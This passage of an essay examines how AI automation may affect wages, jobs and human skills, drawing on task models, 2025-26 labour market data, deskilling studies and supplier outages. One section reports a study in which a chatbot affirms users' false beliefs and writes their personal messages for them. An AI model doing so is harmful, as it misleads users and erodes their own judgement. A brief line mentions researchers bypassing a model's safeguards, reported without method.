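Young women who reached working age after the changeover did much better. They were as likely to have a job as young women in cities without dial telephones. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists, stenographers and secretaries rose by 0.5. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. However, restaurants paid less than the telephone company, and the youngest women were the most likely to end up working in them.

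Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that conversion had almost no effect on young women's overall employment, but by the usual statistical standard they can't rule out a fall as large as the loss of operators' jobs. They also can't rule out a 10 per cent change in wages in either direction. Young women found other work where other employers were hiring, but in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, their employment fell after conversion.

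Telephone users came to depend on the switching equipment and the technicians who maintained it. They often paid more for service, because telephone companies used the cost of the equipment to justify higher charges. They also continued to depend on operators for decades. The industry employed about 153,000 operators in 1940, up from 135,000 in 1920, and AT&T did not finish converting its network until 1978.

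### Working horses

For centuries horses pulled ploughs, carts and carriages while people decided where to go, so an engine could replace the horse without being able to navigate. Engineers could already describe the horse's job using James Watt's unit, horsepower, which measures only how fast something does work.

Early engines created more work for horses. Railways took over long journeys, but horses pulled the cabs and carts that carried people and goods to and from the station. Hand-loom weaving had a similar golden age, when one machine created demand for work that another machine later took over. When lorries, buses and tractors became cheap and reliable, they replaced horses in the streets and then on the farms. By the 1960s working horses were rare in rich countries, and they have stayed rare, although people still keep horses for riding and racing. Farmers came to depend on fuel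 and spare parts, and they could not quickly have returned to horses, which take years to breed and train.

In the early 1980s Leontief expected people to become less important in production, as horses had in farming once there were tractors. He warned that an economy can grow for a long time and still have no use for something it once needed everywhere.

Suppose a horse ploughs an acre a day and eats £5 worth of fodder. The farmer keeps the horse if a tractor ploughs the acre for £6, but once the tractor's cost falls to £3, the horse isn't worth feeding, even if the farmer got it for free. The horse can't work for less than the cost of its food, and it can't retrain for another job. Ricardo made a similar point about human workers in an 1821 letter, which Acemoglu and Johnson quote. He wrote that there would be no demand for labour if machines could do all the work that labour did.

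Unlike horses, people can learn very different jobs, own property, vote and buy what the economy produces. Horses were property, so their owners sold them and bought tractors. Only the ability to learn new jobs helps a person find work, and only if there is some job that a machine can't do for less than the person needs to live on. Owning property and voting could give people an income without work.

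### Why people recovered and horses did not

The machines in these cases had no goals, and all the losses came from their doing what their owners wanted. Customers and later generations mostly gained, while the people who had put years into the old skill were left worse off, sometimes for the rest of their working lives.

None of these changes was a catastrophe for humanity. Total employment recovered in the human cases, although the evidence is much more precise for telephone operators than for weavers or human computers. This supports the agent-centred view that displacement is serious but recoverable. But cloth-making never returned to the cottages and local calls never returned to the switchboard, so people did not recover by taking the work back from the machines, as that view might suggest they could.

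People recovered because other human work remained. Spinners became weavers, at least for a while, and the weavers' children could look for work in factories and on the railways. Human computers operated the calculating machines, and women who might have become telephone operators typed letters or served food. Each machine replaced a narrow part of what people could do. The dial telephone eliminated nearly 2 per cent of young women's jobs in a city, but they could move into some of the jobs that remained. Horses did not recover, because engines replaced the only ability that most employers wanted from them.

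## Whether wages and jobs recover when most mental work can be automated

Economists use task models to work out when wages and jobs recover from automation. These models treat production as a list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a widely used version in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) and *Automation and New Tasks* (2019).

### A share of a growing total

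In this model, automation pushes wages down by taking tasks away from people, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. It also pushes wages up by making production cheaper, so output grows and employers want more of the work that people still do. Technology can also create new tasks for people, which they call the reinstatement effect. For example, calculating machines created the task of writing instructions for their operators. In the model, automation always lowers labour's share of income and new tasks always raise it.

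In the simplest version, output depends on 100 tasks, and buyers spend the same amount on each of them, however cheap some become. If people do 60 of the tasks, they earn 60 per cent of all income. The wage therefore follows a short formula:

average wage = human share of tasks × output per worker

If output per worker is £50,000 a year, the average wage is £30,000. If AI then takes over 20 of the 60 tasks people do and output stays the same, the wage falls to £20,000. Output per worker has to rise by half, to £75,000, to bring the wage back to £30,000. At 2 per cent growth a year, that takes about 20 years. If AI takes over the tasks within five years, output per worker has to grow by more than 8 per cent a year to prevent a fall in wages.

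New tasks make it easier for wages to recover. If firms also find ten new tasks for people, people do 50 tasks out of 110, or about 45 per cent, and output per worker needs to rise by only about a third. Workers fare worst when a machine is only slightly cheaper than they are. A claims system that costs 95 per cent as much as the assessors replaces them in all their tasks but saves only 5 per cent of their cost, so it adds very little to output.

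Under the formula, the smaller the share of tasks people do, the more output per worker must grow to keep the wage at £30,000. It must reach six times its original level if people do 10 per cent of tasks and sixty times if they do 1 per cent, and no amount of growth is enough if they do none.

But the assumption about spending is doubtful. When machines make some tasks very cheap, buyers may spend most of their money on the tasks that stay expensive. If an insurer pays a few pence for software to read a policy and £80 for an assessor to look at a burst pipe, the visit makes up almost the whole cost of handling the claim, even though it is only one of many tasks. People who do only a few tasks can still earn a large share of income if those tasks are essential.

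### If the human tasks run out

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) allows for such indispensable tasks and examines what happens as machines become able to do nearly all the others. It divides jobs into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face, and ranks them by the computing power a machine would need. At any time, machines can do the tasks up to some level in this ranking as well as people can, and only people can do the rest.

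Machines keep automating harder tasks, so wages and jobs depend heavily on whether those tasks run out. The human brain has finite computing capacity, which suggests that there is a hardest human task and that machines will eventually be able to do it. Alternatively, there may be a very long tail of tasks left to automate, perhaps because societies reserve some for people.

In this model, wages can collapse well before machines can do everything. Suppose there are ten machines for every worker, and each machine does as much as a person at any task it can do. People then supply one-eleventh of the economy's capacity to work. As long as more than one-eleventh of the tasks need a person, people are scarce and well paid. Once machines can do more than ten-elevenths of the tasks (about 91 per cent), there is too little human-only work to employ everyone. Some people then have to compete with machines,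 and everyone's wage falls to the price of a machine's work.

In Korinek and Suh's illustration of this case, tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Wages climb steeply until machines do about 80 per cent of the tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85 per cent, to where they would have been without automation. Years of rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

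Korinek and Suh also simulate four possible futures:

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | They grow roughly in line with output, at about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
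| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then begin to recover after about 9 years |

With the parameter values Korinek and Suh chose, wages in the two AGI scenarios end at a little over a third of their starting level, while output grows by 18 per cent a year. The model has a single household that owns all the machines, so it gets richer even as its wages fall, but in a real country people who own no machines would have only their wages.

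The speed of automation affects wages even if human tasks never run out. Automation spreads the available machines over more tasks, so the remaining human work stays scarce only if investment keeps up. Allen explains the end of Engels' pause in a similar way. With Korinek and Suh's values, wages grow fastest, by 18 per cent a year, when machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining human tasks annually. If machines take over 15 per cent, wage growth falls to 6 per cent, and if they take over more than 18 per cent, wages collapse. The exact figures mean little because the values are illustrative, but they show how the same technology can raise wages or make them collapse, depending on the speed of automation.

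The "bout of automation" scenario is the closest to a world in which AI does most mental work while people still do much of the physical work and whatever work the law reserves for them. It is also the scenario in which wages follow the historical pattern and eventually recover, but an assessor who loses a job at 58 could reach retirement before they do.

If production in the model also requires a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall to the machine level, however long the tail of human tasks is. When a tenth of income goes to such resources, wages peak after about ten years, even under business as usual. If the model lets AI speed up research, wages benefit because people as well as machines become more productive.

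### A steady wage and a vanishing share

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models how an economy might look after this transition, assuming that computers can do all economically valuable work and that the supply of computing keeps growing. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that growth would be held back without it, and computers eventually do all of that work. People may keep some of the remaining, supplementary work because the computers needed to do it would be more valuable elsewhere. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated".

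In Restrepo's model, wages settle at the opportunity cost of the computing that could do the same work, meaning what that computing could earn elsewhere. Labour's share of income falls towards zero.

These two results are compatible. Suppose the computing needed to replace one worker would earn £30,000 a year in its best other use. Employers have no reason to pay a worker more than that. A country with a million workers, and enough computing to do the work of 99 million more, produces £3 trillion a year, of which the workers earn £30 billion, or 1 per cent. Each worker still earns £30,000, so wages haven't fallen, but the government would get very little of its revenue from taxing them.

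But the model does not guarantee £30,000. If better software halved the computing needed for a job, the most an employer would pay a person to do it would also halve, unless computing became more valuable. That maximum could fall below what a person needs to live on, as the value of a horse's work fell below the price of its fodder. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion* that Restrepo's results describe a world with abundant computing. Until computing becomes abundant, it might be too expensive to replace many people.

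### Which assumptions decide the result

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what work people will still be needed or wanted for, and how much it will pay. Bottleneck tasks keep wages high as long as only people can do them. Some of these tasks may be physical, since machines need a lot of computing to do things people find easy, such as walking over uneven ground.

Optimists usually put more weight on new tasks. A good reply, from Korinek and Suh, is that new jobs recombine old abilities. The job of writing instructions for AI systems is new, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it. Technology will surely create new jobs, but if machines can already do all the tasks in a new job, they can do that job as soon as it exists.

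Customers may also prefer a person even when a machine could do the job. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible. But somebody has to be able to pay for the work, as Drago and Laine pointed out about human teachers. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, wants the government to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on creating jobs in care, education and public services. Demand for these workers wouldn't depend on other people's wages, but politicians would have to keep funding the jobs.

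### Young workers in exposed jobs

Labour market data from 2025 and 2026 can show whether displacement has begun, but not what happens when machines do nearly everything. The most discussed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses records from ADP, a payroll company that serves roughly one in six American workers. The paper compares workers by age and by their occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do.

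Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other workers after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, according to an early estimate cited in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) updates that estimate, reporting that the gap had widened to 19 per cent by August 2026 but that total employment had changed little. Older workers in the same occupations did much better, as SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, shows for customer service representatives, among others.

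Economists at Google pointed to the obvious rival explanation, interest rates, which rose steeply in 2022. Firms hire less when borrowing is expensive. Other critics blamed over-hiring by technology firms during the pandemic. Occupations exposed to AI may also be unusually sensitive to the state of the economy, in which case a slowdown would look like an effect of AI.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues answer the interest-rate objection fairly well. The pattern remains when they control for changes in interest rates and remote work, and when they exclude the technology industry (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they accept that interest rates affect overall employment but argue that rates don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Excluding technology firms only partly answers the over-hiring objection, because firms in other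 industries may also have hired too many people.

Education and timing are harder for them to explain. They acknowledge in their revised paper that the pattern weakens when they control for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that it is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises the same problem with timing. SIEPR mentions similar findings from the United States and Britain that begin in 2022, when ChatGPT was available only in the last month of the year. Because the gap opened early, AI is unlikely to account for the whole 19 per cent, though it could have widened the gap later. The three researchers call their findings descriptive rather than causal, but Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that the pattern is "not going away."

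### Missing office jobs and shrinking call centres

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US looks at white-collar work as a whole. As Irwin and Brown describe it, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have about 33.4 million if the number had kept growing at its 2005 to 2019 pace. The report attributes the shortfall of 1.5 million to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs.

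That figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. By a simpler count, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Neither measure separates AI from other causes, and the report says that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. Its evidence on entry-level jobs is slightly better. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. However, those industries may also have over-hired the most. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US has more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.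 The group therefore has an interest in AI's effects being important, so its caveats deserve as much attention as its headline figure.

Call centres are a better test because much of their work is conversation that a chatbot could handle. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide employment in October 2026 at 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment moved in step with other office and administrative work until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or declined while other white-collar work kept growing.

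This comparison controls reasonably well for interest rates, which should also affect other office work in the same countries. It doesn't rule out over-hiring by call centres in particular, and the date when the two trends diverged doesn't prove why they did. Revelio Labs does describe employers' plans that suggest AI is a cause. The chief executive of the call-centre company TaskUs has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 per cent. Most former call-centre workers in these countries have not moved into better jobs. Only 10.8 per cent of those who change jobs move into technical support, software and similar work, where typical pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half move into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

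The Philippines looks like an exception. Its outsourcing industry, which includes call centres, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that revenue is still rising but employment is growing more slowly. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune (2026) that AI makes it easier to trade work across language barriers. If so, AI could move call-centre work from rich countries to poorer ones before eliminating it, which would fit Revelio Labs' finding that the decline began in rich countries. The sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky gave Fortune another explanation, that AI may not yet be good enough to do the job.

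### Studies that find little

Edlich and Slok (2026) detect no effect of AI on employment but a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth, mostly among the lowest paid. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, they compare 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They measure exposure by what people actually use Anthropic's Claude for, and test whether jobs and wages in heavily exposed occupations changed after 2023 relative to the rest. Their method removes shocks that hit all occupations equally, such as a general slowdown, but not shocks that hit the exposed occupations harder, as interest rates could have. Averages for whole occupations can also hide losses among the young, so the result doesn't contradict the payroll study.

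McKinsey Quarterly reports that the Budget Lab at Yale has found no clear effect of AI across the whole economy. It also reports an estimate by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that remote work, which makes novices harder to train, explains much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues control for remote work, so they and the New York Fed economists disagree about how much it matters.

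In the task model, output per worker rises when a machine takes over many tasks and does them much more cheaply. Economists at RBC, a Canadian bank, point out that labour productivity grew by more than 3 per cent a year when computers and the internet spread, compared with an annual rate of 0.8 per cent in the latest quarter they looked at. This slow growth suggests either that AI hasn't replaced much work yet or that its savings have been small.

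Taken together, the studies make it likely that firms are hiring fewer young people for some exposed jobs partly because of AI. Nobody has measured how much of the decline is due to AI. The evidence doesn't show mass displacement, and it gives little basis for predicting what more capable systems will do.

### Whether recovery is a law

The task model gives no support for treating the historical recoveries as a law of economics, as is sometimes done. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (2019), a summary of Acemoglu and Restrepo's work, attributes the rapid wage growth of earlier periods to other technological changes that offset automation. Their analysis of American industries suggests that this offset had already weakened before generative AI. Over the preceding three decades, automation displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks did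 less to bring them back and productivity grew more slowly.

In the past, recovery depended on having enough work that machines couldn't do, or couldn't do cheaply, and on investment keeping pace with automation. Both conditions may continue to hold for a long time with AI. A weaver's grandchild could earn a living as a clerk because no machine of the period could read a letter and answer it. But if AI systems can learn each new job as quickly and cheaply as people can, the next generation won't be able to make a similar move, a situation with no precedent in the record since 1785.

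## Whether people and organisations can take the work back

If the insurer's claims system breaks down, doubles in price or starts making decisions the board dislikes, the firm can return to human assessors only if enough people still know how to assess a claim. That knowledge can be lost through deskilling, in which skilled people get out of practice, or beginners never learn, because a machine does the task.

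### Harder cases and less practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation can leave people with harder work and less preparation for it. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator, who also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Even a motivated operator can't watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Taking over is also difficult, because machines often fail when something unusual has happened, and an operator who rarely controls the machine has had little practice even in normal conditions.

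Bainbridge noticed that this problem can stay hidden for a generation. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, so they still have the skill, but their successors never learned it. She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

An assessor in the claims office might once have seen forty dented cars for every suspicious fire, and learned from the cars what an honest claim looks like. If the AI system settles the car claims, the assessor sees only fires and loses that way of learning, even though this sounds like a better use of an expert.

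### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the centres switched the system on or off according to the date of the examination.

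The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after it. The same 19 doctors did all of them without AI. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

These doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and after the change they still did almost half of their examinations without AI (648, compared with 734 with it). They are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. If AI caused the drop, they more likely got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less carefully without it. They might lose that habit as quickly as they formed it.

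AI may not have caused the drop at all. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation, a general trend or a change in the patients could explain a difference between two periods. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men, but the drop remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also advised against blaming AI alone. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed.

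A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

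| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did clearly better or worse after using AI than before. But the results don't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, they are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. AI hadn't helped these doctors find more polyps, so they had little reason to rely on it. The trial also couldn't have detected a loss in the ability to spot very small growths.

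Two other publications are mildly reassuring. An editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes the findings as "a reassuring signal". *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six people. The Norwegian trial is larger than the Polish study and followed doctors for longer, so it deserves more weight. Experienced endoscopists may lose some ability when they use AI routinely, but nobody has established that they do.

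### Learning to program with an assistant

The evidence on beginners is more worrying when AI can do the whole task. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers had to write two short programs using an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code). Half could ask an AI assistant for explanations or finished code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

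The programmers with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why a program doesn't work. People who use AI to write programs need this skill to check the results. The programmers with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some people learned well with the assistant. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about the code it had written, typically scored 65 per cent or more, while those who let it do most of the writing or debugging typically scored below 40 per cent. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, so the keener learners may have asked better questions. Some of these groups also had only two to four members.

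The experiment covered one task, with a quiz straight afterwards, so it doesn't show how much people know after a year of working this way. The finding is still fairly credible, partly because Shen and Tamkin did the work at Anthropic, which sells AI for programming and would presumably have preferred a different result.

The difference between the programmers and the Norwegian doctors may depend on which parts of the work the AI left to them. An endoscopist using AI still moves the camera and examines the bowel, and the system's marks can teach a beginner where to look, while a programmer who pastes in finished code skips the step that teaches the skill. If this is right, the insurer's trainees would learn more from a system that highlighted an odd sentence in a repair estimate than from one that drafted the whole decision.

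### Letting a chatbot decide

People can also hand over decisions they are able to make themselves. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs about their situation, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their values.

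A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. Reality distortion potential means a conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example because the chatbot agrees that the neighbours are spying on them. Value judgement distortion potential means the user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong. Action distortion potential means the user hands over personal decisions or actions. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, and the chatbot wrote the exact messages, including emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

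Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in at least one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and under 1 per cent of those about software.

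Signs of actual harm were rarer still. Users appeared to have adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and to have acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. Some who had sent messages written by the chatbot regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The percentages are probably too low, since most people who regret following advice don't go back to tell the chatbot.

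Claude models also did the rating. On conversations that people had rated too, more than 95 per cent of the models' ratings were within one level of the human rating, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. Among conversations on which users had sent feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may reflect a change in who sends feedback. Users also rated such cases better than average, so companies that train models on users' approval have a reason to be careful.

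Sharma and colleagues found some people who said they couldn't get through a day without the chatbot, but the study mostly shows people ceding judgement in single conversations, and they could take it back the next day. However, the researchers, who include Raymond Douglas, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest that teams of people and AI could outcompete people who work alone. If the people in those teams cede their judgement, important work could reflect human values less and less well before AI has replaced anybody.

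### The claims office after five years

An organisation can lose an ability even if none of its staff forgets anything. Suppose the insurer introduces its claims system without dismissing anyone. It stops taking trainees, and 15 per cent of its assessors leave each year to retire or change jobs. The original 200 become 170 after one year, then 145, 123, 104 and, after five years, 89:

200 × 0.85⁵ ≈ 89

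After ten years, 39 are left. The managers have never made a decision that felt like giving up the ability to assess claims, and the 89 might look like a strong team because they all have at least five years' experience.

If the system then fails, 89 people working at the old speed can handle about 44 per cent of the claims. If they are out of practice and take 50 per cent longer on each one, they can handle about 30 per cent. A 19-day interruption would leave a backlog of 10 to 14 days' worth of claims. Some customers would live with a leaking roof for longer, but the firm would probably survive.

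A permanent loss of the system would be much worse. Suppose training an assessor takes two years and each experienced assessor can teach one newcomer at a time. Suppose also that all newcomers stay until they qualify, while experienced staff keep leaving at 15 per cent a year. With 89 experienced assessors, the firm would need up to four years to get back to 200. With the 39 who remain after ten years, it would need about six years, and after twenty years without trainees, about twelve. Teaching would also leave experienced assessors less time for claims.

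The insurer could recover faster by hiring assessors from its competitors, but only if they still employ some. If all the firms automate at about the same time, they will have to compete for the same shrinking group of people. The insurer would probably switch to another AI system instead, and its safety would then depend on how many suppliers there are and whether they could all fail at once.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation need not be permanent as long as people keep the right to decide, have a replacement available and have institutions that can change the arrangement. The insurer's board can cancel its contract with the supplier at any time, but with no assessors or second supplier, cancelling it would close the claims department.

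### When a supplier is cut off

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Three days later the US government ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to them, including its foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who had a program calling Fable 5 about once a minute, recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order.

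Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find weaknesses in software. According to Anthropic, weaker models still on sale could find the same weaknesses. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after about 19 days.

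The shutdown shocked foreign customers and governments. Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, reported alarm among European and Canadian leaders. In Birchall's *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to get'* (2026), Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, calls an American cut-off a possibility that "almost nobody took seriously until this weekend" and adds that Europe had no ready alternative. American companies face the same uncertainty about their own products, which the government will be able to suspend with little warning until Congress acts, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

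The episode was a mild test of dependence, though. The models had been on sale for three days, so hardly anyone could have reorganised an office around them or forgotten how to work without them. Anthropic's older models kept running, and the error message Willison's program received recommended one of them, Opus 4.8. According to Birchall, European businesses were unsettled to discover that a foreign government could cut off systems they use every day. If the order had covered every American model and had come after five years of reliance, the insurer would have had to fall back on its 89 assessors.

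Failures of older kinds of software have already done more visible damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many computers one at a time, and some businesses needed days to recover. The damage spread widely because the affected organisations had all bought the same product.

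A longer failure in early 2024 disrupted work much like the insurer's. Criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which passes medical bills between American hospitals and insurers. Its systems were down for weeks, and many hospitals could no longer get paid in the usual way. In an American Hospital Association survey that March, 94 per cent of the hospitals surveyed said the attack had hurt them financially.

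Depending on a system can harm people even when it works for almost everyone. India's Aadhaar programme identifies more than 1.3 billion people by fingerprints and other biometric data, and it has helped many of them receive government payments directly. But when it fails to recognise someone, that person may go without food rations or a pension (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026, *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*). The people affected are disproportionately poor and the least able to prove their identity another way.

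All of these systems came back or kept working for most people, so none of the cases shows a society permanently losing the ability to do something important. They show that an order, an error or a crime can cause a disruption. A country can prepare for all three in much the same way, by having more than one supplier and a way to carry on without any of them. But preparation costs money, and in a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute that Birchall cites, 43 per cent said that cost and performance outweighed concerns about depending on foreign technology.

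### Skills people can afford to forget

People have lost many skills without coming to harm. Few can now weave a shirt, plough with a horse or calculate a logarithm, and most are better off for having spent their time on something else. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about sailors who rely on satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values.

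The same reasoning applies to endoscopists. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that doctors who routinely use AI detect adenomas 8.1 points more often than before when it is on, and 6 points less often when it is off. Patients as a group then benefit as long as AI is on in more than about 43 per cent of examinations. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different studies, and Pedersen and colleagues note that recent work in ordinary clinics has raised doubts about the benefit. Even so, a doctor's unaided skill is valuable to patients mainly when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

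Forgetting a skill is therefore fairly safe when people who lack it can still tell that the machine has failed, can get a substitute that hasn't failed for the same reason, and can wait until it arrives. If no substitute exists, they must be able to wait until somebody relearns the work from surviving teachers or good instructions. The table applies these conditions to five skills.

| Skill | Would people notice a failure? | Could the alternatives fail too? | How long could people wait? |
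|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on paper | Usually, if they can estimate the answer | Hardly, since calculators work separately | Until they find another calculator |
| Weaving by hand | Yes, because they can see and feel bad cloth | Unlikely, with mills in many countries | Months, in the clothes they have |
| Navigating by the stars | Perhaps not until the ship is off course | Yes, if someone jams the satellite signals | Hours, or less near a coast |
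| Finding adenomas unaided | Rarely, because a missed adenoma leaves no trace in the report | Yes, if hospitals use the same system | Weeks, for most patients |
| Assessing insurance claims | Rarely, because each customer sees only one decision | Yes, if insurers rely on the same few models | Days or weeks |

The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars, then resumed the training in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. A weekend sailor who stays near the shore can still forget the skill fairly safely. The risk of losing a skill therefore depends on who loses it as well as on which skill it is.

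Mental work often fails the first condition. A customer can feel that a shirt is badly woven, but can't easily tell that an insurer has paid £900 too little for a roof, because checking the decision takes much the same knowledge as making it. An error can therefore go on for years after the last person who could have spotted it has retired, and the usual measures of cost and speed wouldn't reveal it. Weyl and colleagues call one version of this problem "execution without verification", in which text and decisions become easy to produce while people's capacity to check them remains scarce.

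### Keeping a skill that nobody needs today

Airlines have dealt with Bainbridge's problem for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying but pilots must be able to take over. After finding an increase in manual flying errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. Pilots also train regularly in simulators, where they can practise handling an engine failure that they may never experience in the air.

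*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) describes a study in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and read the instruments fairly well, even if they had practised little. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the moving map, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. If thinking skills decay faster than manual ones, office workers could lose more of their skill than pilots, since they rely almost entirely on thinking.

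Working without AI some of the time is not always enough to maintain a skill either. The Polish endoscopists worked unaided in almost half of their examinations and still found fewer adenomas than before, although something other than AI may explain the decline. Practice probably works better when someone checks the results and tells people what they missed.

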